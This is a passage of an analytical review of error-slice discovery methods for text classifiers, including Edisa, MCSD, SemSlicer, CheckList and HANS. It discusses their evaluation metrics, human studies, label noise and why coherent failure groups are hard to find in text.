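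These precisions are hard to explain. If half of the texts in the mixture have the planted feature, a program that puts every text into one group should have a precision of at least 50% and a recall of 100%. Either the mixtures weren't half and half or Hua and colleagues calculated precision in a way they don't describe. Readers can still use the figures to rank the two programs, but not to judge how good either one is.

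The second test used the real datasets, with surface and syntactic features for the first six and pragmatic features for the Jigsaw comments. For each error slice, Hua and colleagues used a significance test to find which features were more common inside the slice than outside it, then computed homogeneity and completeness for those features. They also ran Edisa with only the representation and with only the distance from the correct label.

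| Method | Features detected in at least one slice | Homogeneity | Completeness | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 73% | 14.7% | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Domino | 72% | 13.6% | 63.2% | 20.2% |
| Edisa, representation only | 53% | 18.7% | 55.7% | 21.9% |
| Edisa, distance from label only | 61% | 14.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

These are plain averages over the nine datasets. The paper prints weighted averages that put Edisa clearly ahead, but applying its own formula to its individual results doesn't produce those averages. The plain averages for the four methods are almost equal. The version that used only the representation had the most homogeneous slices, though it detected the fewest features.

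A homogeneity of 14.7% means that in a slice of 100 texts, about 15 were errors with the relevant feature. Results varied widely around this average, with Edisa's homogeneity at 41% on the comments about religion but 3.8% on QNLI and 2.4% on SST-2. Texts about religious groups usually name the group, which probably makes them easier to cluster than texts that share a grammatical construction.

A slice can score high on completeness without being coherent. A slice made of a random 60% of the model's errors would include about 60% of the errors with negation, about 60% of those with a passive verb, and so on for every feature on the list. Its completeness would be about 60%, and its homogeneity for each feature would be about that feature's share of all the errors. Edisa's scores on QNLI, 3.8% homogeneity and 60.1% completeness, are what such a slice would produce for rare features. The paper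 doesn't score random groups of the same sizes. Doing so would have shown how much of the completeness was due to chance.

The percentage of features detected has a similar problem. With 20 independent slices, a feature unrelated to errors has a 64% chance of passing a test at the 5% level for at least one of them. Hua and colleagues do not report the number of error slices or any correction for repeated testing.

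### Using the groups to improve a model

The third module, Improve, tests whether flagging these texts is useful in practice. Leaving them out raised accuracy on the remaining texts by an average of 4.0 percentage points for BERT, 4.2 for RoBERTa and 1.2 for ELECTRA. For BERT and RoBERTa, the gain was about 2 points larger than the gain from leaving out the same number of least confident predictions, but for ELECTRA it was almost no larger.

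Hua and colleagues also changed the model's answers on the flagged texts. With two possible labels, this helps only if more than half of the answers were wrong. On QNLI, Edisa flagged 313 texts for BERT, which had misclassified 188 of them. Reversing all 313 answers would correct 188 and make the other 125 wrong, a net gain of 63 in 5,463 texts, or just over one percentage point. BERT's average gain of 2.8 points came mainly from the comments about gender (9.6) and race (11.7). BERT had misclassified 43% of the gender comments, hardly better than guessing. With ELECTRA, reversing answers lowered accuracy slightly on average.

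Finally, they used Edisa to choose which texts to label next while training BERT on QNLI. They started with 1% of the training data and repeated the experiment ten times. Between 3,000 and 10,000 training texts, Edisa worked significantly better than choosing texts by low confidence, with Domino or at random. By 16,000 texts, choosing by low confidence had caught up.

These three uses don't require knowing what the texts in a slice have in common. The gains are further evidence that Edisa can find errors, but they don't measure the coherence of its slices.

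### What a fixed list of features leaves out

DEIM counts a slice as coherent only if its members share one of the 38 features. Edisa doesn't use this list when it forms slices, so its search is free of predefined hypotheses, but the evaluation still depends on them because someone had to guess beforehand which features might matter.

The list leaves out some of the best-known causes of error. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis was the most common cause in Naik and colleagues' sample of NLI errors, but DEIM has no feature for it, or for antonyms, world knowledge or sarcasm. If Edisa had gathered all the sarcastic reviews in SST-2 into one slice, DEIM would have scored the slice by whether those reviews were long or contained negations. A low score can therefore mean either that a slice is incoherent or that its examples share a property that isn't on the list.

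Hua and colleagues acknowledge two other simplifications. Edisa assigns each text to only one slice, although a text can be difficult for several reasons, and DEIM assumes that one feature can describe a slice. Some weaknesses take two features to describe, like the NLI pairs with a negated hypothesis and the label "neutral". DEIM could identify that slice only as "negation".

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, make the same objection to benchmarks with predefined slices and propose a measure that doesn't need such slices. They link each example to its *k* nearest neighbours in a representation. A group's compactness is the average number of links from each member to other members. For example, if members have on average 6 of their 10 nearest neighbours inside the group, its compactness is 6. Their program, MCSD, looks for a group of limited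 size with a high total loss and many internal links.

They tested it mainly on images but also on CivilComments, where a BERT model classified online comments as toxic or not. The table also includes PlaneSpot, another clustering method.

| Method | Toxic comments: accuracy | Toxic comments: compactness | Harmless comments: accuracy | Harmless comments: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 61.2% | – | 90.9% | – |
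| Spotlight | 48.6% | 5.10 | 91.0% | 7.33 |
| Domino | 56.1% | 5.98 | 87.9% | 6.55 |
| PlaneSpot | 46.3% | 1.65 | 96.5% | 2.99 |
| MCSD | 25.2% | 8.56 | 60.8% | 7.67 |

MCSD found the groups with by far the lowest accuracy. On the harmless comments, Spotlight's group was almost as compact as MCSD's, but BERT's accuracy on it was no lower than average, so it wasn't a failure group.

The compactness scores are weaker evidence for MCSD because it is the only one of the four programs that directly maximizes this measure. Compactness also indicates coherence only if texts close together in a representation share a feature a person could name, which is what needs testing. Yu and colleagues showed that, on images with predefined slices, compactness ranked the methods in nearly the same order as the older scores did, but they report no such check on text.

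Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from the toxic group and ten other toxic comments, and asked for the main difference in order to describe the group. ChatGPT described the group's comments as defending marginalized people and criticizing conservatism. Yu and colleagues read the comments, agreed that most were favourable to minorities, and inferred that BERT tends to treat such comments as harmless even when they are toxic. They didn't measure BERT's accuracy on other toxic comments that fit the description.

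### People's descriptions of discovered groups

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people find discovered groups of images coherent. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and produced 60 groups of pictures in which it often failed to detect an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. The tools Domino and PlaneSpot each formed 20 groups, and the other 20 were random samples of errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups without knowing how the groups were formed. For each group, they saw 20 pictures, described the kind of picture on which they thought the network did badly, and marked the pictures that matched their description.

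The researchers then searched for other pictures that fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points below its average for the object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They found fewer than 15 matching pictures for each of the other 44, so the results leave out the rarest groups.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Pictures that matched the description, out of 20 |
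|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

For correct descriptions, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. For matching pictures, both Domino and PlaneSpot did significantly better than random errors. Domino may have had a small advantage, because it clusters pictures with CLIP and the researchers also used CLIP to search for matching pictures, although they checked the matches by eye. About one description in three was right when people saw only an unsorted sample of mistakes, which is how most researchers did error analysis on text.

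Johnson and colleagues' most important finding is that a group's coherence, measured by how many of its pictures match a description, has almost no correlation with whether the description is correct (0.06) or with the size of the accuracy gap (0.08). When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot had formed. Earlier evaluations had assumed that a description that fitted most of a group identified a real weakness.

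Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is the tools' tendency to select errors. A tool might gather the undetected giraffes standing behind trees and leave out the detected ones that were also behind trees. The group then looks like a weakness of the network even if trees make no difference to detection. SEAL's groups of reviews could mislead in the same way, because SEAL discards correctly classified texts before clustering.

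People often disagreed about what a group showed. Three students described each of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, such as "broccoli on pizza" for one of them. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. Experts using Errudite had also disagreed about error categories, although they started from published definitions.

These results are for photographs of familiar objects, which a person can take in at a glance. With text, a group of twenty 80-word reviews means reading 1,600 words, and what the reviews share may be a tone or an implication. Groups of texts are therefore probably harder to describe correctly, although we can't tell from this study how much harder.

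### Later tests on text

Since 2023, researchers working on text have mostly tried to help with describing groups or checking them. In *DISCERN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) used two large language models in a loop to write precise descriptions of a text classifier's systematic errors. They report that people interpreted the errors more efficiently, and over 25% better in relative terms, with these descriptions than with examples from a cluster. This supports the worry that people find a cluster of texts hard to interpret without a description.

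SemSlicer is meant for checking a description that somebody already has. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) let a user enter a criterion such as "Muslim". The program turns it into a yes-or-no question, adds a few labelled examples, and has a language model answer the question for every text in the dataset. SemSlicer includes a comment about religious alliances with Saudi Arabia that a search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss. Yang and colleagues also note that half of the eight causes of error Naik and colleagues had suspected in NLI, such as antonyms and real-world knowledge, are hard to detect with an ordinary program. A language model can judge these, though its mistakes distort the measured error rate just as a crude slicing function's do. It may also apply the criterion too broadly, since a comment about Saudi Arabia isn't necessarily about Muslims.

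In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that the program work without human help. Their program repeatedly picks a comment, asks a person whether it belongs to a given slice, and learns from the answers to recognize the slice's other members. They tested it on Jigsaw comments, using representations from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and slices that people had already defined. For a slice called "disagree", based on readers' reactions, the best version correctly classified 85.8% of comments as members or non-members using only 250 of 12,504 labels.

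That figure is hard to judge without knowing the size of the slice. If a fifth of the comments belong to it, a program that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. In tests of a simpler version of the program on several slices, a few hundred labels were enough for "female" and "christian", but results for "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that slices with similar vocabulary are easier to identify, which fits the pattern in Edisa's homogeneity scores. Their test measured how well a program can complete a slice that a person already has in mind, not the model's error rate on the slice or whether the program could have discovered it alone.

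Slice discovery on text remained a small field. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), most work had concentrated on image classification, with a few narrow text tasks such as sentiment analysis. *BehaviorBox* compares two language models instead of looking for one model's errors, because what counts as an error is much less clear in generated text. *CASPER* (2026) notes that Edisa is limited to classification and to encoder models like BERT, which represent text but don't generate it. Even for images, *HiBug2* (2025) found no standard way to evaluate slice discovery methods.

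Nobody seems to have repeated Johnson and colleagues' experiment on text. People would describe groups of sentences, and researchers would then measure the model's accuracy on new sentences that fit each description. Finding those new sentences used to be the main practical obstacle, but a tool like SemSlicer could now collect them.

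## Why coherent groups were hard to find in text

The weak results on text had several causes, and better clustering could have fixed only some of them. Most of these causes also limited people who used queries, code or rules.

### Texts have no ready-made attributes

Reviews have no columns, unlike the census table that Slice Finder searched, so an analyst who wants to group them by tone or subject first has to find a way to compute those attributes.

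People usually sliced text data by properties that were easy to compute. For their 2024 paper on SemSlicer, Yang and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluations of their models. The projects used 17 kinds of slice. Nearly all came from information already in the dataset, such as the language of a text, or from a few lines of code, such as its character count. Topic was the only kind that needed a trained model, and it accounted for 3 of the 282 uses in their table.

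Simple code misses many of the texts it should find when the attribute depends on meaning. Yang and colleagues tried to collect the texts about location from a set of 196 texts about hotels. A search for the word "location" found 6% of the location texts. They then read 30% of the correct examples and wrote a longer search with words such as "walk", "near" and "neighborhood", which found 65%.

Standard language tools supply more attributes, but they make mistakes. Naik and colleagues needed pairs of sentences that contradict each other through an antonym, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Their program guessed which sense of a noun or adjective a sentence used, then looked up its opposite in WordNet. When three annotators checked 100 of these pairs, a majority found a contradiction in only 86. A program that searched a dataset for antonyms this way would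 make similar mistakes.

The best answer to this problem came after these tools, when language models could judge meaning directly. Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. They scored it by F1, which is high only if the program finds most members of a slice and selects few other texts. The average was 71.6% for the best automatic version and 75.9% when a person also edited the instructions. With human editing, SemSlicer scored 95.8% on texts about hotel prices but 10.9% on online comments about men. Some of the low scores reflect gaps in the reference labels. Yang and colleagues checked 40 selections that had been counted as wrong in four low-scoring slices and thought that 24 of them belonged, such as comments that mention "church" in the slice for Christians.

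One slice of 6,000 comments is estimated to cost less than $10 even with human editing, compared with $432 for crowd workers. An analyst in 2020 who wanted to group reviews by an attribute like irony had to pay people, write a poor approximation in code or do without.

### Reading takes longer than looking

D'Eon and colleagues adjusted their method, Spotlight, for this difference between images and text. For photographs, they used spotlights with a total weight of 2% of the dataset, because a person could scan the pictures for something in common. For reviews and questions, they used 5% and had to rely on word statistics.

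A human test of NLI examples gives a rough idea of how long it takes to read through a group of examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, paid crowd workers to judge whether one short sentence entails another, for example whether "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The 95 people whose answers they kept took 8.9 seconds per pair on average. At that speed, answering yes or no for fifty pairs takes more than seven minutes, and looking for a feature that all fifty share would take longer. Reading fifty 80-word reviews would take about 17 minutes at an ordinary speed.

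Many people also read carelessly when the work is dull. McCoy and colleagues included ten very easy pairs as a check and rejected the 105 of 200 participants who got any of them wrong. They had spent less than half as long on each pair as the other participants.

Rajani and colleagues tried to represent texts visually. Their tool, SEAL, could send a group's label to DALL-E mini, a text-to-image generator, so that a user unfamiliar with frozen custard, for example, could see what it looks like. But the picture shows the topic of the reviews, not the errors. Written descriptions like DISCERN's are more useful.

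Because text is slow to read, analysts can check only a limited number of groups and can easily miss what the texts in a group have in common. But this doesn't explain why the texts in many groups had so little in common.

### What a representation places close together

Clustering relies on a network giving similar vectors to the members of a failure group, but ordinary training doesn't require this. DistilBERT's last hidden layer has 768 numbers, and with two possible labels, the model's probabilities depend on only one weighted sum of them. To correct a sarcastic complaint that the model classifies as praise, training has to change that sum, but it doesn't have to move the complaint's vector closer to those of other sarcastic complaints.

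The remaining numbers in the representation may still encode a great deal, including information from pretraining, but the distance between two texts depends on all the numbers, so those that vary most have the most influence. Suppose one number encodes a review's topic and another encodes sarcasm. Phone and novel reviews differ by 3 on the first number, and sarcastic and sincere reviews differ by 1 on the second. A sarcastic phone review is then at distance 1 from a sincere phone review and at distance 3 from a sarcastic novel review. A clustering program would group the two phone reviews together, even though the representation distinguishes sarcastic reviews from sincere ones.

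A network can have information available without using it for a task. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which BERT did well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires identifying the subject. But after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT wrongly labelled as entailment every pair in which the subject and object swap places, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

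Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that other researchers had trained very accurate name recognizers on BERT's representations. But when Ribeiro's team fine-tuned BERT to decide whether two questions mean the same thing and then changed a name in one of them, BERT still labeled the questions duplicates 35% of the time. So even if a representation contains information about names or grammar, an analyst can't conclude that the model handles them correctly.

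Neither comparison measured which examples lay close together, so both support the argument about clustering only indirectly. The groups themselves are mixed evidence. Spotlight's SQuAD groups followed article topics to some extent, and SEAL's groups had names like "Dentist reviews" and "Frozen custard reviews". But SEAL prompted GPT-3 for topics, so GPT-3 would probably have named one even if the reviews in a group had also shared a tone or a grammatical construction.

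Language is one feature that the representation clearly did separate. d'Eon and colleagues ran a second clustering program, GEORGE, on the same Amazon reviews, and it also put many of the Spanish ones together. GEORGE clusters the examples of each label separately, so every cluster contained reviews with only one label. This doesn't show that the network arranges texts by label, because it would happen with any representation.

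d'Eon and colleagues say that they don't understand how the arrangement depends on a network's design and training. On images, general-purpose representations led to better groups than the classifier's own last layer. The same change might help with text, but a general-purpose representation can also place texts by topic.

### Errors in the relation between two texts

In NLI and question answering, errors often arise from the relationship between two texts. Naik and colleagues sorted 100 errors by hand, and at least 41 were of this kind, most of them cases of word overlap.

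An example from McCoy and colleagues shows why searching for words can't find such a cause. The first column of this table comes from them, and the second column completes the pattern.

| Premise | Hypothesis: "The actor paid the judge" | Hypothesis: "The judge paid the actor" |
|---|---|---|
| "The judge was paid by the actor" | Entailed | Not entailed |
| "The actor was paid by the judge" | Not entailed | Entailed |

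A model that predicts entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis gets two of the four pairs right and two wrong. No single word or phrase predicts the errors. Every word occurs in all four pairs, and a phrase such as "by the actor" in the premise, or "actor paid" in the hypothesis, occurs in one correctly classified pair and one misclassified pair.

A combination of phrases does predict the errors: the model is wrong when the premise contains "by the actor" and the hypothesis contains "judge paid". But this rule doesn't cover doctors and lawyers, so a dataset with many professions would need a separate rule for each pair, and each rule would cover very few examples. iSEA's random forest might also discard the phrases before combining them.

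Attributes can also be computed from both texts at once, as Errudite and iSEA did for word overlap. But all four pairs in the table have complete overlap, so this attribute can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. An attribute that recorded whether the person who pays in the hypothesis also pays in the premise could. A parser can supply much of the information needed, but someone has to think of the attribute first.

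Clustering has an advantage here in principle, because BERT processes both texts together and its representation can encode how they relate. The published tests provide little evidence on whether it does so usefully. Rajani and colleagues demonstrated SEAL on sentiment and acknowledge that they didn't test its labels on tasks that depend on function words such as "by".

### Wrong labels among the high losses

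A wrong label makes a correct prediction look like an error. Suppose that 3% of the labels in a dataset with two classes are wrong, that a model is truly right on 97% of the texts, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. An apparent error then occurs in two ways:

- the model is wrong and the label is right: 0.03 × 0.97 = 2.91%
- the model is right and the label is wrong: 0.97 × 0.03 = 2.91%

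If a two-class classifier gets 3% of examples wrong and, independently, 3% of the labels are wrong, the apparent error rate is 5.8%, and wrong labels cause half of it. In another 0.09% of cases, the model and the label are both wrong, so the prediction counts as correct. As models improve, wrong labels cause a larger share of the apparent errors.

| True accuracy of the model | Apparent error rate | Share caused by wrong labels |
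|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21.8% | 11% |
| 90% | 12.4% | 22% |
| 97% | 5.8% | 50% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 75% |

Mislabeled examples often make up a higher share of the examples with the largest losses. If a complaint is mislabeled as positive and the model correctly gives it a 99% probability of being negative, the loss is 4.6. A real mistake on a difficult review, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 30%, has a loss of only 1.2.

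Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) used this in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned a successor of BERT, sorted held-out texts by loss and had people check the labels from the highest loss down. This simple method found wrong labels more reliably than more complicated methods did. SEAL started from almost the same list to look for a model's weaknesses. This helps explain why some of its groups consisted of mislabelled texts, as did most of the highest-loss reviews read for the Spotlight paper.

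The number of labels found to be wrong depends on who checks them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels by comparing them with a simple model's predictions. Five crowd workers then read each of the 1,310 flagged film reviews from IMDB and each review in a sample of 1,000 from the 533,249 flagged Amazon reviews. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

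Chong and colleagues noticed that some workers had spent implausibly little time reading. They repeated the check on the same reviews with stricter controls, and agreement between workers rose sharply. The percentages below are of the whole test set for IMDB and the whole dataset for Amazon. Those for the second check are calculated from its counts.

| Dataset | No majority for the given label: first check | Second check | Majority for one other label: first check | Second check |
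|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Amazon | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The first two columns of percentages include reviews on which the workers couldn't agree, and many of those are probably ambiguous rather than mislabelled. The last two columns count only reviews with a clear alternative. The 3% in the worked example is therefore near the top of the range for IMDB. All these figures leave out wrong labels that the program didn't flag, so the true rates could be higher.

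Even the lower estimates of questionable labels matter for a tool that clusters the examples with the highest losses. The top 2% of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews by loss is 500 reviews, and the estimates imply 173 to 725 questionable labels in the test set.

Not all of those label errors would have losses in the top 2%, however. Chong and colleagues found that the losses on real label errors overlapped considerably with those on correctly labelled reviews, whereas labels changed at random stood out. People tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of text, and a model trained on their labels can learn the same mistakes. An analyst then sees a low loss and a prediction marked correct, even though both the model and the label are wrong.

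The natural remedy is to check labels before clustering, and sorting examples by loss makes this practical. Someone has to read the examples, because a program that deleted those with the highest losses would also delete the model's most confident mistakes. Barnes and colleagues found that a quarter of the sentences all four of their classifiers got wrong were mislabeled, and the rest were real errors.

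### Failures missing from the test data

Tools that group existing examples can't group examples of a weakness if the test set contains almost none, no matter how good the algorithm is. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers exposed several serious weaknesses by first guessing what might go wrong and then writing new examples.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that NLI models relied on three shortcuts, which all predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats part of the premise. They based this on the design of the models and on MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, where the shortcuts nearly always gave the right answer. They then built a test set, HANS, by filling each of 30 sentence patterns with different words 1,000 times. The shortcuts give the right answer for only half of these pairs.

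| The model predicts entailment if the hypothesis is | Example where this fails | Training pairs for and against | BERT where the shortcut works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
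| A complete clause or phrase of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, guessing would score 50%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project scored 97%, so the pairs were answerable.

The 261 counterexamples are less than 0.07% of the training data. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get them right by associating negation with contradiction. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same proportions would contain six or seven counterexamples, and only three or four without that clue. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. iSEA's threshold of 5% support would require 500 examples, and even a person reading all of BERT's roughly 1,600 errors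 might not notice a pattern in six of them.

The scarcity of counterexamples was probably the main cause of the failure. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored 100% on all parts of HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI. Part of this gain came from learning the patterns themselves. In one version, they left out the passive sentences that entail their hypothesis but kept those that don't, and BERT then misclassified every example of the omitted kind.

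Naik and colleagues based their hypotheses on the errors they had sorted by hand. Besides the appended phrases, their stress tests included antonyms and numbers. The model they had analysed scored 74.2% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs but 15.1% on antonyms and 21.2% on numbers, both below the 33% expected from guessing. They had to take the premises for the number test from algebra problems because most pairs in MultiNLI's development set don't involve quantities. The low antonym score may also reflect word overlap, since the sentences in each pair differ by only one word.

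Later models did better but still had trouble. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports about 60% accuracy for BERT-type models when "and true is true" follows the hypothesis, roughly 20 points below their usual score. Repeating the phrase several times raised accuracy again. This is hard to explain if low word overlap is the cause, because every repetition lowers the overlap further. A test can therefore expose a real weakness even when the assumption behind the test is partly wrong.

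CheckList, the tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, helps people think of such tests. It gives users a list of abilities that most language tasks require, such as handling negation or the order of events, and suggests three kinds of test for each one:

- simple sentences with a known answer
- edits that shouldn't change the model's answer, such as replacing one city with another
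- edits that should change the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a complaint

Users can turn one sentence, such as "I didn't love the food", into hundreds by supplying alternatives for "didn't", "love" and "food".

The results for negation show that a slice of the test set can be misleading. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the 18% of SST-2's validation sentences that contain a negation, compared with 92.7% overall, so a slicing function for negation would not have revealed a problem. But BERT misclassified 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and 74% of sentences where neutral words separate the negation from the praise. RoBERTa got 7.2% and 30.2% of the same sentences wrong. In question answering, a larger BERT model with an F1 of 93.2% on SQuAD got every question like "Who is not an actor?" wrong when the passage gave two people's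 jobs.

A test made of invented sentences measures an error rate but not support or error share. Customers may rarely write sentences like the one about the plane, and a team choosing what to repair still needs to know how often they do.

### Which obstacle mattered most

SemSlicer allows a rough test of how much the lack of attributes had limited analysts. Yang and colleagues used its best automatic version to look for slices on which a model was significantly less accurate than average. There were seven such slices among the 26 known ones, and the analysis using SemSlicer's versions found all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

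A slice didn't have to be accurate to show that a model did worse on a group. SemSlicer's slice of comments about women had an F1 of only 42.5%. The toxicity model was 93.5% accurate overall, 87.3% accurate on the true slice, and 89.4% accurate on SemSlicer's version. The errors in SemSlicer's slice shrank the accuracy gap by about a third, but it was still statistically significant. Once language models could judge the texts, a person who guessed the right group could usually check the guess.

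Guessing the right criterion is harder. Yang and colleagues took every criterion in this test from the datasets. In a separate trial with a researcher who studied how people and language models judge social behaviour, the first criterion was "gender", and SemSlicer returned texts that merely contained words like "she". The researcher realized only after reading them that the subject of interest was power imbalance. New slices on that subject led to findings the original analysis had missed.

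CheckList provides the best evidence that people lacked ideas about what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 problems that they considered worth fixing. The six who received short descriptions of the abilities to test found 5.5, and the six who also received tools for generating sentences found 6.2, so the descriptions alone accounted for most of the improvement. A Microsoft team whose sentiment model had already been through many rounds of testing also found new problems in a five-hour session, some of them with tests that Ribeiro and colleagues hadn't thought of.

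Language models can propose hypotheses as well as check them, as in DISCERN, but there is limited evidence on how well they propose them. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, automatic methods had only mixed success in recovering known failure groups.

For weaknesses that occur in the test data, the hardest obstacle to overcome therefore seems to have been the need for a good hypothesis, while later tools seem to have helped most with the lack of attributes. For a weakness like the one HANS exposed, a person or program also has to write examples that reveal it.
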